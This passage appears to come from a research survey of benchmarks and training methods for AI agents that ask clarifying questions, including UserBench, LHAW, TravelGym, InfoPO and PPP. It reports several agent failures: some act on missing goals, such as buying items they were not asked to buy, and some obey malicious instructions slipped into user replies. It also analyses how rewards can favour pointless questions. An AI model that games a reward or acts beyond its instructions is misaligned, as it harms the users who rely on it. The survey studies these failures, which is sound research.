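This agent's prompt described its job as completing tasks "fully autonomously" and then told it to ask for help instead of making assumptions. An agent could reasonably give more weight to either instruction.

UserBench tests only for missing details, so a good score is no evidence that an agent will report a problem or check before it spends money.

### When the answer arrives

An answer is less useful if the agent has already built its work on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this with 84 of LHAW's rewrites. The researchers turned off the question tool and supplied the missing information themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They sent the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model took with the complete request.

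The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. The benchmarks are MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, the software repair test.

| Benchmark and missing information | At the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
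| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

The clearest result is for MCP-Atlas tasks with missing goals. A message sent 10% of the way through the task recovered nearly all the lost performance, one at 30% recovered a quarter of it, and one at 70% did not help. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent that starts in the wrong direction has few actions left to correct its mistake.

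The paper concludes that information about inputs, such as where to find the data, stays useful until about halfway through a task. The evidence from MCP-Atlas is weak. Agents that got the information 30% or 50% of the way through succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never got it. With 28 combinations of model and task, that is a difference of about one success. This benchmark can't show when information about constraints is useful, because agents did equally badly with and without it. Neither benchmark had enough cases of missing context, meaning background knowledge, to show a trend.

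On SWE-Bench Pro, a message at 90% still raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points for goals, inputs and constraints, although the abstract also states that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. Late answers may have helped because a programmer can often correct finished code. The design also hides some of the effect of delay. Some of these tasks took a single action with the complete request, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. An agent with an incomplete request may also work for longer than usual, in which case "90%" comes well before the end.

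Late answers can waste work even when the agent recovers. On the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that didn't appear in runs with the complete request rose from zero when the message came 10% of the way through the run to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. These figures are an upper limit on the wasted work, since some of those actions may have helped the agent understand the task.

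In the sessions where agents could ask questions themselves, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Newer models have since replaced both, as well as Gemini 3 Flash. The paper concludes that no model asks at the best time, because information about goals is most valuable at the start. But these sessions used office tasks, where the timing of that information made no measurable difference. Agents succeeded on 8% to 12% of tasks whenever they received it, and on 12% when they never did. The models may well ask too late in general, but this comparison doesn't show that asking late lowered their success on these tasks.

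Asking immediately has a drawback too, because the agent may ask for something it could have looked up. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, which explored the code before asking, learned nearly as much from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. The agent should probably settle the goal first, then look briefly at the files and data before asking about them.

### Comparing agents fairly

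To compare two models, researchers need to give them the same tasks, tools, harness, simulated user and limits on time or turns. UserBench largely does this, but its results apply only to agents told to ask questions. A shared prompt also isn't necessarily neutral, since DeepSeek-V2 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reacted to the same wording in opposite ways. A better comparison would use at least two prompts, one that permits questions and one that urges them, and report the results for each.

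Someone choosing between products will use each model in its own harness, so it makes sense to test each one that way, as long as nobody attributes the results to the models alone.

Asking more often shouldn't count as better in itself. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying questions made users more satisfied but also less careful, so they accepted more wrong answers unchanged. Replies to an agent's questions can also carry malicious instructions, and *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were more likely to obey such instructions in replies than in ordinary tool results.

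To interpret a published asking rate, readers need to know the exact wording of the prompt, the harness and its settings, and whether anyone answered the agent's questions. They also need separate rates for complete and incomplete requests, and for each reason for contacting the user. The rate also depends on when the researchers stopped counting. Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked for questions only in the first three turns of their prompt experiment, so an agent that read the code for ten turns and then asked the right question would have been recorded as not asking.

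## Why simple tasks make weak tests of asking

A simple task gives a test designer little to hide. If someone tells a household agent to "put a mug on the desk", the main thing they haven't said is which mug. The nearest one will probably do, and if it doesn't, swapping it takes a few seconds. Because the answer to a question rarely matters in tasks like this, an agent that never asks and an agent that asks only when the answer matters will both do well, and their scores won't distinguish them.

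### When a question is worth asking

Pu and colleagues write that an ideal agent asks a question when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of asking. They measure value and cost separately and leave combining them for later work. The idea is older than language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, one of which is to use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while considering its cost.

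A simple version of the rule needs three quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking, measured in the same units as L. If the agent acts on its guess, it loses nothing with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, and the answer fully settles the matter, it loses only c. The agent should therefore ask when

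(1 − p) × L > c

The table applies this rule to three invented requests, with L = 1 and c = 0.15.

| Request | p | (1 − p) × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: "Put a clean mug on the desk." | 0.9 | 0.10 | Act |
| Key detail removed: "Put a clean mug where I'll need it." | 0.5 | 0.50 | Ask |
| Oblique, but the agent decodes it: "I'm taking my coffee to the desk, and there's no clean mug there." | 0.9 | 0.10 | Act |

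The oblique request is harder to read than the clear one, but an agent that understands it has no more reason to ask, so the request tests its interpretation. For an agent that can't decode the hint, p might fall to 0.5, and then it should ask. The same request can therefore test asking in a weak model but not in a strong one.

The stakes matter as much as the wording. If a mistake is so easy to fix that L is only 0.1, the agent should never ask, because even a guess that is certain to be wrong loses less than a question. If L is 10, as it might be when the agent is deleting files, it should ask even at p = 0.9. A benchmark that scores only pass or fail and doesn't penalize questions in effect sets L to 1 and c to 0, so the agent should ask whenever it has any doubt.

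If asking settles the matter only with probability q, and the agent otherwise uses its guess, the condition becomes q × (1 − p) × L > c. At p = 0.75, with L and c as in the table, the agent should ask if asking always settles the matter (0.25 > 0.15) but not if it does so half the time (0.125 < 0.15).

The agent may also be able to look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that handle several tasks for one person, where a search takes up the agent's time but leaves the person free to help with something else. In a simulated kitchen or a small shop, looking around takes little time and can raise p enough that the agent doesn't need to ask.

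### How simple tasks distort the test

Removing a detail from a simple task often changes nothing, because the agent can fill it in. LHAW labels such rewrites benign and keeps some of them to catch needless questions. A test without that label wrongly counts an agent that sensibly carries on as having failed to notice the missing detail.

Designers can avoid this by removing more detail, but the request may then become artificial. Few people would say "Put something in container", an example from the household tests based on ALFWorld. An agent that asks about a sentence that looks broken may still overlook a missing detail in an ordinary request.

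A short request also tends to have a single, obvious gap. In "put a mug somewhere", the word "somewhere" shows the agent what to ask about. In a long brief, the agent would have to find the gap among many other details and decide whether it mattered.

Results from LHAW suggest that asking helps more when a request is missing two details instead of one. Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from tool-use tasks in MCP-Atlas. Averaged across five models, access to a simulated user raised the success rate by 20 points when one detail was missing (from 51% to 71%) and by 34 points when two were (from 39% to 73%). The published percentages fit 38 rewritten requests with one missing detail and 62 with two. These didn't all come from the same tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled.

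Finally, a test can penalise a reasonable default. Suppose a shopper asks for a cotton shirt under $30 and the agent picks a white one. If the hidden goal is a black one, the agent fails, although many people who leave out the colour would be happy with white. The designer has assumed a large L for a detail that may matter very little.

UserBench mostly avoids these problems, even in its smallest scenarios, because a random pick from the plausible options is correct only 23% of the time.

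### Stripped requests in a shop and a household

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Gregory Matsnev pairs ALFWorld-Clarification, the household test described earlier, with WebShop-Clarification, a shopping test built the same way. In half of the shopping tasks, Matsnev removes words such as "black" and "leather" and clauses such as "with color: black", leaving the product type and the price limit. Each task has a label recording whether Matsnev removed anything, and the score compares this label with whether the agent asked.

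The results below are for his own prompting method. At each step, the agent rates how incomplete the request is from 0 to 1, and it must ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or more. Precision is the share of its questions that came on incomplete tasks, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked.

| Model | Shop: precision | Shop: recall | Household: precision | Household: recall |
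|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 55% | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 26% | 71% | 73% |

An agent that always asked would have a precision of about 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67%. In the shop, only GLM-4.7 beat that, with 76%. In the household, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS reached 72%, and the other models did no better than always asking.

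All five models were more precise in the household than in the shop, and four of them also noticed more of the incomplete tasks there. This fits the idea that obvious gaps are easier to spot, since "Put a mug somewhere" looks unfinished, while a request for a jacket under $60 looks like any other shopping query. Judging by the figures, GPT-5.1 asked only about 15 times in the shop, four of them on incomplete tasks, so its low precision there isn't enough to show that it did worse than chance.

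The WebShop labels are also questionable. The prompt reserves a rating of 0 for a goal with exactly one correct solution, but a complete WebShop request can have many. For instance, the request for black jeans in Drift-Bench++ had 14 suitable purchases before anyone removed the price limit. An agent that took the prompt literally could decide that such a request was incomplete and ask a question, which the test would count as needless.

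The fixed cut-off is also a problem. Under the asking rule, an agent should ask when 1 − p is greater than c / L, so the right cut-off depends on the stakes. Matsnev used the same cut-off for every task and tested how much changing it affected the results. In the household, GPT-5.1's recall was 62% at a cut-off of 0.25, 48% at 0.5 and only 4% at 0.75. Much of a model's apparent readiness to ask can therefore depend on the cut-off in the prompt.

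In both tests, the agent only has to issue a fixed command, not write a question. The results therefore show whether it asked, but not whether it knew what to ask. Matsnev acknowledges both this limitation and the artificial gaps, and recommends that future tests use naturally ambiguous requests and judge the agent's questions.

### Goals reduced to keywords

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) damaged requests in a different way and measured the effect. In ALFWorld, they reduced a goal such as "put a kettle in the shelf" to keywords such as "kettle shelf". In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, they removed part of a rule. For example, an agent might have to put a substance in the red box if its melting point is above 150°C and in the green box if it is below, but the instructions it sees mention only "the box"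 in both places.

Each model attempted 150 tasks per environment under three conditions: the full request, the damaged request with the option to ask questions, and the damaged request without that option. A model that asked a relevant question received the full request. The table shows success rates for three of the five models, and how often they asked no questions when they could.

| Environment | Model | Full request | Damaged, could ask | Damaged, couldn't ask | Asked nothing |
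|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.7% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.3% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 99.3% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 53.3% | 47.3% | 56.0% |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-5.6-Sol | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 78.7% |
| ScienceWorld | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.3% | 58.7% | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-8B | 26.7% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 45.3% |

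The drop in performance from the full request to the damaged one without questions gives a rough estimate of (1 − p) × L, the most a question could gain. For GPT-5.6-Sol in ALFWorld, the estimate is 0.007. "Kettle shelf" contained nearly everything the model needed, so it was right not to ask. In ScienceWorld, the estimate is 0.487, so asking would have helped far more than it could plausibly have hurt, yet the model asked nothing in 79% of its attempts. Of the ScienceWorld tasks it had solved with the full request, it failed 62 with the damaged one, and it asked no questions in 59 of those.

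Across all five models and three environments (ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop), agents asked nothing in 82% of the attempts in which they could have asked. That figure combines serious failures in ScienceWorld with attempts in ALFWorld where not asking was sensible, so by itself it is weak evidence about the agents' judgement.

The same damage to a request also affected models differently. Keyword requests lowered Qwen3-8B's success in ALFWorld by about 25 points, so it had good reason to ask, and it asked in 44% of its attempts. A test that treated every damaged request as a reason to ask would rank Qwen3-8B above GPT-5.6-Sol, which understood the keywords and completed far more of the tasks.

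In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the entire goal with "xxxx" partway through a task. They left the earlier actions and the current surroundings visible and told the models they could ask. GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop.

Whether the agent acted depended heavily on its earlier steps. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when those steps suggested what to do next, for example after it had picked something up and arrived at a closed safe, but in only 28.9% when they didn't. Simple environments offer few possible actions, so the next one is often easy to guess even when the goal is missing.

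Some of these actions were harmless, because an agent that opens a safe can close it again, but buying the wrong product is worse. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the prompt didn't state the user's goal, reasoned that the user probably wanted grey because it had just selected grey curtains, and bought them. In 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged that requirements were missing and acted anyway. Nobody sends "xxxx" as a request, so these rates don't predict ordinary behaviour, but they show that an agent can notice that information is missing and still not ask for it.

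### Where asking raised success

Drift-Bench++ applies the same kinds of fault to a simple shopping task and to customer service, which allows a comparison of how much asking helps in each. In the online shop, the agent that couldn't ask had a success score of 52.5%, and the best of ten methods that allowed questions reached 58.0%. In retail customer service, the scores were 49.9% and 71.6%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the stakes. Customer service agents change orders and bookings, so a misunderstanding does more damage than in a product search, which makes L larger in the asking rule. This is plausible, but the scoring also differs. WebShop gives partial credit, while a retail task passes or fails as a whole, so one wrong detail lowers the score less in WebShop even if the shopper would care about it just as much.

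Two further experiments help separate the explanations. In the standard version, each request has one fault and the user may later change their mind. The researchers ran another version in which the user's goal stays fixed, and a third in which each request has four faults. The table gives the success score without questions, the best score with questions, and the gain in points. The standard row covers ten methods of asking, and the other rows cover two.

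| Version | WebShop | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.5 → 58.0 (+5) | 49.9 → 71.6 (+22) | 46.6 → 59.5 (+13) |
| Fixed goal | 61.6 → 62.7 (+1) | 73.4 → 86.9 (+13) | 56.9 → 63.1 (+6) |
| Four faults | 36.7 → 55.7 (+19) | 47.4 → 72.7 (+25) | 6.8 → 51.7 (+45) |

In WebShop, asking barely helped when there was one fault and the user's goal stayed fixed. The agent that scored 62.7% recovered every hidden requirement in 77% of the conversations that had any, but it scored only one point higher than an agent that couldn't ask. Most of the gain from asking in the standard version of WebShop therefore seems to depend on the user changing their mind, which has little to do with whether the original request was vague.

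Adding faults to the request had the opposite effect. With four faults, the gain in WebShop rose to 19 points, nearly as large as the gain in the standard retail tasks. The shop and its scoring hadn't changed, so the stakes can't be the whole explanation. A test in a simple shop becomes more informative when guessing one detail correctly is no longer enough to succeed.

### What simple tasks are good for

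Simple tasks have advantages for researchers. The designer knows exactly what is missing, and a program can check the result, such as whether a mug is on the desk. By contrast, Pu and colleagues had to run an agent several times on every candidate rewrite to sort LHAW's office tasks. Short tasks also cost little to run, which allowed Liu and colleagues to run 6,750 complete attempts in their experiment with damaged goals.

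A simple task also makes it easier to rule out lack of skill as the reason for a failure. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 95% of the ALFWorld tasks when given the full request, so a large drop on a damaged version would have suggested that the missing information was the cause. WebShop is less useful for this because the same model succeeded on only 36% of the full requests, and most of its failures had causes other than missing information.

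Simple tasks may be most useful for detecting needless questions. "Put a clean mug on the desk" leaves so little open that an agent has almost no reason to ask. In Matsnev's household test, the published figures imply that DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked questions on roughly two thirds of the tasks with complete requests, and GPT-5.1 on about 3%. This difference would be much harder to establish with long office tasks, where people could disagree about whether a request was complete.

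A simple test can still misrank methods for harder work. Pu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting agents on LHAW's office tasks. The simpler prompts tended to do best overall, but prompts that made the agent plan or review its work did better on the outcome-critical rewrites, especially when the agent could ask questions.

### Better designs and what they cost

Designers can check whether a question is worth asking before they include a rewrite. They would run agents on the original and the rewrite without letting them ask, and keep the rewrite as a test of asking only if the drop in success exceeded the chosen penalty for a question. This takes several extra runs per task, and designers would need to repeat it for new models, because GPT-5.6-Sol may succeed on a rewrite that makes Qwen3-8B fail.

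Hiding two or more important details makes a lucky success less likely. But Pu and colleagues warn that removing more information can turn the request into a different, valid task. Hiding more details also makes it harder to tell which missing one caused a failure.

AmbiBench solves this by having the user never want the app's default for an omitted detail, which lowers p artificially. An agent tuned on such a test could end up pestering people about details they don't care about. Designers could instead let the default be right as often as it is for real users. They would need data on what people actually choose, and more runs to get a stable score, since guesses would sometimes succeed.

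Mistakes would matter more in tasks where the agent spends money, sends messages or deletes files. Researchers have to simulate the services these tasks use so that they can reset them after each run. Longer tasks give an agent more ways to fail, so every model would also need to attempt them with full information.

A test could also score an agent by adding up the harm from its mistakes and the burden of its questions, instead of marking it down whenever it doesn't ask. An agent that chose white for a shopper who barely minded would then be penalised very little. People will disagree about how much a wrong colour or an interruption should count, so researchers could report the total for several values of c to show whether the ranking of agents depends on that choice.

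Researchers can keep oblique rewrites in the test if they report their scores separately, as a measure of how well an agent understands hints. Each rewrite would need a plainly worded version for comparison, which would double the number of runs.

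## What training on these tests changes

Training an agent on a test makes it better at whatever the test rewards, which may not be the same as understanding users. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and a program gives each attempt a score called a reward. Training then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring attempts.

### From UserBench to TravelGym

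UserRL, the training framework by Qian and colleagues, has eight environments. One of them, TravelGym, is UserBench with another 925 scenarios for training. IntentionGym comes from IN3 and TauGym from τ-bench, and the others include games such as guessing what the user is thinking of. Qian and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on five environments, including TravelGym, and kept the other three, including IntentionGym, for testing.

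Before reinforcement learning, the models learned to imitate about 1,000 of GPT-4o's highest-scoring conversations. Models trained without this step performed worse at first and soon stopped improving.

TravelGym keeps UserBench's rewards of 0.2 for a valid search or question and up to 1 for an answer. Qian and colleagues compared two ways of turning these into a score for the whole conversation. One simply adds them up. The other, called reward-to-go, counts later rewards for less:

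R = r₁ + 0.8r₂ + 0.8²r₃ + …

Here, r₁ is the reward in turn 1, r₂ the reward in turn 2, and so on. An answer worth 1 point counts as 0.64 in turn 3 but only 0.13 in turn 10.

Training also has to divide credit between turns. When each turn got only its own reward, training collapsed, because many turns earn nothing even when they help the agent later. The researchers tried giving every turn the same credit, crediting each turn for the rewards that followed it, and rescaling the rewards so that even a turn that earned nothing got some credit.

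The method of scoring the whole conversation mattered more than the method of dividing credit among its turns. With equal credit for every turn, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.565 across the eight environments with reward-to-go scoring and 0.508 with simple addition. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.527 and 0.466, respectively.

On TravelGym, training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.141 to 0.509 and brought Qwen3-8B to 0.573. GPT-4o scored 0.364 without this training. The score leaves out the points for searches and questions, so the trained agents must have found better options, but it doesn't show how.

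The trained agents may have learned what the traveller wanted, or they may have learned to try more options. TravelGym ends a conversation when the agent has found every best option or run out of turns, and by default it doesn't penalise wrong answers. The main results don't include the share of preferences that the trained agents got the traveller to reveal, which would help show which they learned.

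The reward can also encourage questions whose answers the agent ignores. Suppose an agent has one answer left to give and expects it to score V. If it first asks a question with a chance p of bringing out a preference, it expects 0.2p from the question, and its answer is now worth 0.8V because it comes a turn later. Asking pays if

0.2p + 0.8V > V, which simplifies to p > V

An agent that picks at random from the plausible options has a V of about 0.2. It gains from any question with more than a 20% chance of success, even if it ignores the reply. (This calculation follows from the reward values and isn't in the paper.) During training, an agent may therefore learn which questions the simulated traveller accepts before it learns to use the hints.

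IntentionGym also tests clarifying questions, but the models never trained on it, so it offers some evidence of how well the training transfers. Qwen3-4B's score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81 there, while its TravelGym score more than tripled. This suggests that much of the TravelGym gain was specific to TravelGym, although Qwen3-4B had less room to improve on IntentionGym, where GPT-4o scored 1.90.

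Qian and colleagues also tested the trained models with people in two of the games. In the guessing game, Qwen3-4B's success rate was 61% with GPT-4o as the user and 78% with people. The game was easier with people because they gave fuller clues, such as that an event happened in the past, "but not that far", while GPT-4o could answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe". Without results for the untrained models with people, the comparison doesn't show how much the training helped.

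### Rewarding useful replies

UserRL rewards a question if the simulated user's rules say it was a good one. *InfoPO* instead adds a reward based on whether the reply affected what the agent did next. It calculates how probable the agent's next step was given the reply, and how probable the same step would have been if the reply had read "No information found." The reward is

log P(next step | reply) − log P(next step | no information)

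averaged over the pieces of text that make up the step.

Suppose the traveller complains about changing planes and the agent then recommends a direct flight. If the recommendation had a probability of 60% with the complaint and 10% without it, the reward is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, treating the recommendation as a single piece of text. If the complaint didn't change the probability, the reward is zero.

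The information reward helps when every attempt at a task gets the same score. Training compares the attempts in a group with each other, so the model learns nothing from identical scores. At the start of training, 38% to 42% of the groups in UserRL's environments had identical scores. *InfoPO* gives the information reward the most weight in these cases and reduces that weight as the scores spread out.

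The paper also proves that an agent needs enough information of this kind to identify the user's goal reliably. If there are M equally likely goals and the agent must never be wrong, the rewards must add up to at least log M on average. The proof applies to an idealised version of the method, because it compares each step with an average over all possible replies instead of the fixed sentence used in training.

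An agent can have enough information and still fail. If it takes the complaint about changing planes as a request for a shorter layover, it still changes its next step and earns the reward. Only the score for the final answer can correct that mistake. Training Qwen3-4B on the information reward alone raised its TravelGym score from 0.277 to 0.352, compared with 0.589 for the full method.

They also checked whether the information reward encouraged vague questions that get long replies. Among the turns with the highest information rewards, 59% were questions about specific details and 12% were general, open questions. General questions became much more common when the weight of the information reward stayed fixed throughout training.

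### Changing the user during training

In EAU, Cai and colleagues let the simulated user and the environment change while the agent learns. A coding agent reads the training logs and can adjust the simulated user's rules, add rewards or alter the training settings. In TravelGym, for example, it can change how often the traveller volunteers a preference and the number of wrong options. These changes apply only to training, so the final test stays the same.

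The table compares the methods, including PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that EAU builds on. The averages cover seven of UserRL's eight environments.

| Method | TravelGym, Qwen3-4B | TravelGym, Qwen2.5-7B | Average, Qwen3-4B | Average, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.277 | 0.441 | 0.426 | 0.338 |
| UserRL | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.509 | 0.508 |
| InfoPO | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
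| PPO alone | 0.468 | 0.596 | 0.522 | 0.568 |
| EAU | 0.615 | 0.595 | 0.623 | 0.632 |

All the methods clearly beat the untrained models, but the differences between the methods on TravelGym are much smaller. For Qwen2.5-7B, EAU did no better there than PPO alone. Its higher average came from other environments, especially IntentionGym and one in which the agent works out a hidden rule for numbers.

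It's also unclear how much these TravelGym scores depend on discovering users' preferences. In *InfoPO*'s breakdown by scenario, untrained GPT-4o mini scored 0.600 on both Travel-22 and Travel-444, although the second has three times as many preferences. In the original UserBench results, by contrast, scores were lower when there were more preferences per aspect. The breakdown may contain errors, though, because it lists the same eight scores for two different models trained with different methods.

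EAU's training log shows more clearly how the simulated user's rules affect how often an agent asks questions. In ColBench, a test of collaborative programming, the coding agent changed the rules so that the simulated user volunteered facts more often. The agent being trained succeeded more often, but its question-asking rate fell from 40% to 26%, so the coding agent reversed the change. If the coding agent had looked only at success, it would have kept a change that taught the other agent to wait for help.

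Another change let the user reveal three facts per reply instead of one, and some replies then gave away the reference solution. The coding agent reversed this too. A third problem was that the rule requiring a minimum number of questions ignored any turn that contained both a question and an answer. This bug left 41% of the attempts stuck until the coding agent fixed it.

### Rewarding questions that are easy to answer

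*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes more account of the burden on the user. Its environment, UserVille, uses vague versions of software problems from SWE-Bench and research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research. In most of the software experiments, the agent only has to name the functions that need changing, and is scored by the F1 between its list and the correct one.

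Rewriting the software problems shortened them from 194 words to 11 on average. When the agent couldn't ask questions, F1 was 64.50 with the precise requests and 44.11 with the vague ones. (The paper's introduction presents these as the scores without and with interaction, but the trained agent scored only 56.26 on vague requests when it could ask, so 64.50 almost certainly belongs to the precise ones.)

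Before further training, letting Seed-OSS-36B ask questions didn't help, because it asked poor ones. Sun and colleagues therefore trained it with PPP, a method named for productivity (success at the task), proactivity (how much effort the questions demand from the user) and personalization (whether the agent asks in the way the user prefers).

GPT-5 Nano plays the user and sorts each question into one of three classes:

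| Effort | What the user has to do | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give an answer that is in the original, precise request | A single bonus of 0.05 if every question is low-effort |
| Medium | Think about a question the request doesn't cover, then decline to answer | −0.1 per question |
| High | Do extra work, such as reading code or documentation | −0.5 per question |

An agent that asks two low-effort questions and one medium-effort question loses the bonus and 0.1 points. A high-effort question subtracts half the points that a fully correct solution earns. Unlike TravelGym, UserVille gives no extra points for a second or third good question, so asking more is worthwhile only if it improves the solution.

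In the evaluation, a session counts as high-effort if it contains at least one high-effort question. It also counts as high-effort if the agent gives a wrong solution to a vague request without asking anything, because the user would have to find and correct the mistake.

In preliminary tests, penalties alone cut the number of questions the agent asked per task from 4.65 to 0.81 and raised the share of good questions from 51% to 90%. Adding the bonus raised these figures to 1.10 and 93%.

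The personalization reward adds 0.05 if the agent follows the user's preference about questions, and subtracts points if it doesn't. There are 20 preferences, 12 for training and eight for testing only. Some are realistic, such as asking one question at a time or offering multiple choices. Others are odd, such as including a joke or using at least five languages.

After training, the agent asked a question on 100% of vague software requests, up from 50%, and on 85% of vague research questions, up from 51%. It still rarely asked about precise requests of either kind, so it hadn't learned to ask every time.

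However, the model could have learned to tell vague requests from precise ones by their length. The vague software requests were about one seventeenth as long as the precise ones, and training included 12 vague requests for every precise one. A better control would include short requests that are complete and long ones that leave out something important.

The rewards for good questions were also unnecessary for finding the right functions. An agent trained on task success alone had an F1 of 56.77, slightly higher than PPP's 56.26. But it asked less considerately, with only 42% of its sessions being low-effort for the user, compared with 76% for PPP.

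The training also helped with vague requests in the full software task, in which the agent has to write the fix. The success rate on 100 such requests rose from 29% to about 36%, but it fell slightly on the precise versions, from 56% to about 53%.

### What people thought

Averaged over the three measures and both kinds of task, the trained model scored 62.04 and GPT-5 scored 40.40. GPT-5 was almost as good at finding functions, with an F1 of 55.83. More than half of the gap in the average comes from one measure, the share of software sessions in which the agent followed the user's preference about questions. GPT-5 did so in 13% of sessions and the trained model in 89%.

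Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agents on 100 full software tasks. They planned 300 evaluations, one per task for each of three models, or about nine per person.

| | GPT-5 | Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | Seed-OSS-36B, trained with PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated average | 40.40 | 45.32 | 62.04 |
| People's overall rating | 3.79 | 3.45 | 3.75 |
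| Tasks resolved with people | 85% | 70% | 71% |

The large lead over GPT-5 disappeared when people did the rating. Two thirds of the simulated average depends on how the agent asks, but people may care more about whether it fixes the problem. They may also mind less if a useful question is in the wrong format.

The training made the model more pleasant to work with. Participants rated it higher than the untrained version, even though its task resolution rate was only one percentage point higher. It asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other models, and participants considered the number of questions about right 79% of the time.

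Some participants complained that the trained model's questions were too general, too numerous or repetitive, and that it kept returning to the same point when they couldn't supply a detail. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other two models, although it had asked almost none with the simulated user. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator rating effort differently from people.

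Unlike typical users, the participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix, so they could answer questions that someone reporting a bug might not understand, and could tell when the agent was going wrong. This may help explain why even the untrained model resolved 70% of the tasks with people, compared with 29% of the vague requests in the simulation.

### Beyond the training simulator

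To find out whether PPP had merely adapted the agent to GPT-5 Nano, Sun and colleagues tested it with four other models as the user.

| Simulated user | F1 | Low-effort sessions | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano (used in training) | 56.26 | 75.55% | 89.26% |
| GPT-5 | 58.06 | 89.45% | 83.25% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56.66 | 85.55% | 83.73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.65 | 86.90% | 95.88% |
| GPT-4o | 54.66 | 74.85% | 92.12% |

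F1 changed little, so the agent didn't depend on GPT-5 Nano's particular wording to find the functions. But all five models come from OpenAI and played the user under the same rules, so the test doesn't show how the agent would cope with a user who follows different rules, such as one who answers a general question with several details. The models also judged the agent's questions, so the differences in the last two columns may reflect how strictly each model judged.

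UserRL has a similar limitation. Its models trained mostly with Qwen3-32B simulating the user and still did well when tested with GPT-4o in that role. They generally did better if they had also trained with GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues think this is probably because the agent had already adapted to GPT-4o's way of interacting, though a stronger simulated user may also provide better training.

Other experiments show that an agent can learn a simulator's habits in ways that weaken its wider ability. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a highly predictable simulated user earned higher rewards during training than one trained with a more varied user, but became less competent at the tasks. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained with a single simulator adopted narrow strategies that worked poorly with other simulators and with people.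 Training an agent alongside several simulators that were also learning raised its success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 14%, and a study with people found a similar gain.

The simulator may also need to learn from real conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small chat assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*). One simulator was a language model told to play a user, as in TravelGym and UserVille. Training with it earned the assistant higher rewards, but people preferred the trained version to the original only 51% of the time. The other was the same language model after further training on messages people had sent to chatbots. People preferred the assistant trained with this one 58% of the time.

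Using a larger model for the simulator improved the assistant only when the simulator was trained on real messages, not when it was role-playing. These were ordinary chat assistants, so the size of the effect could differ for agents that plan trips or repair software. On a separate test built from real conversations, the advantage of the simulator trained on real messages was largest for creative writing, with no clear difference for maths or coding.

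Phan and colleagues similarly found that agents trained with their purpose-built user simulator, which had learned partly from human conversations, did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did better with all nine of the other models that played the user in testing, but those were still simulated users.

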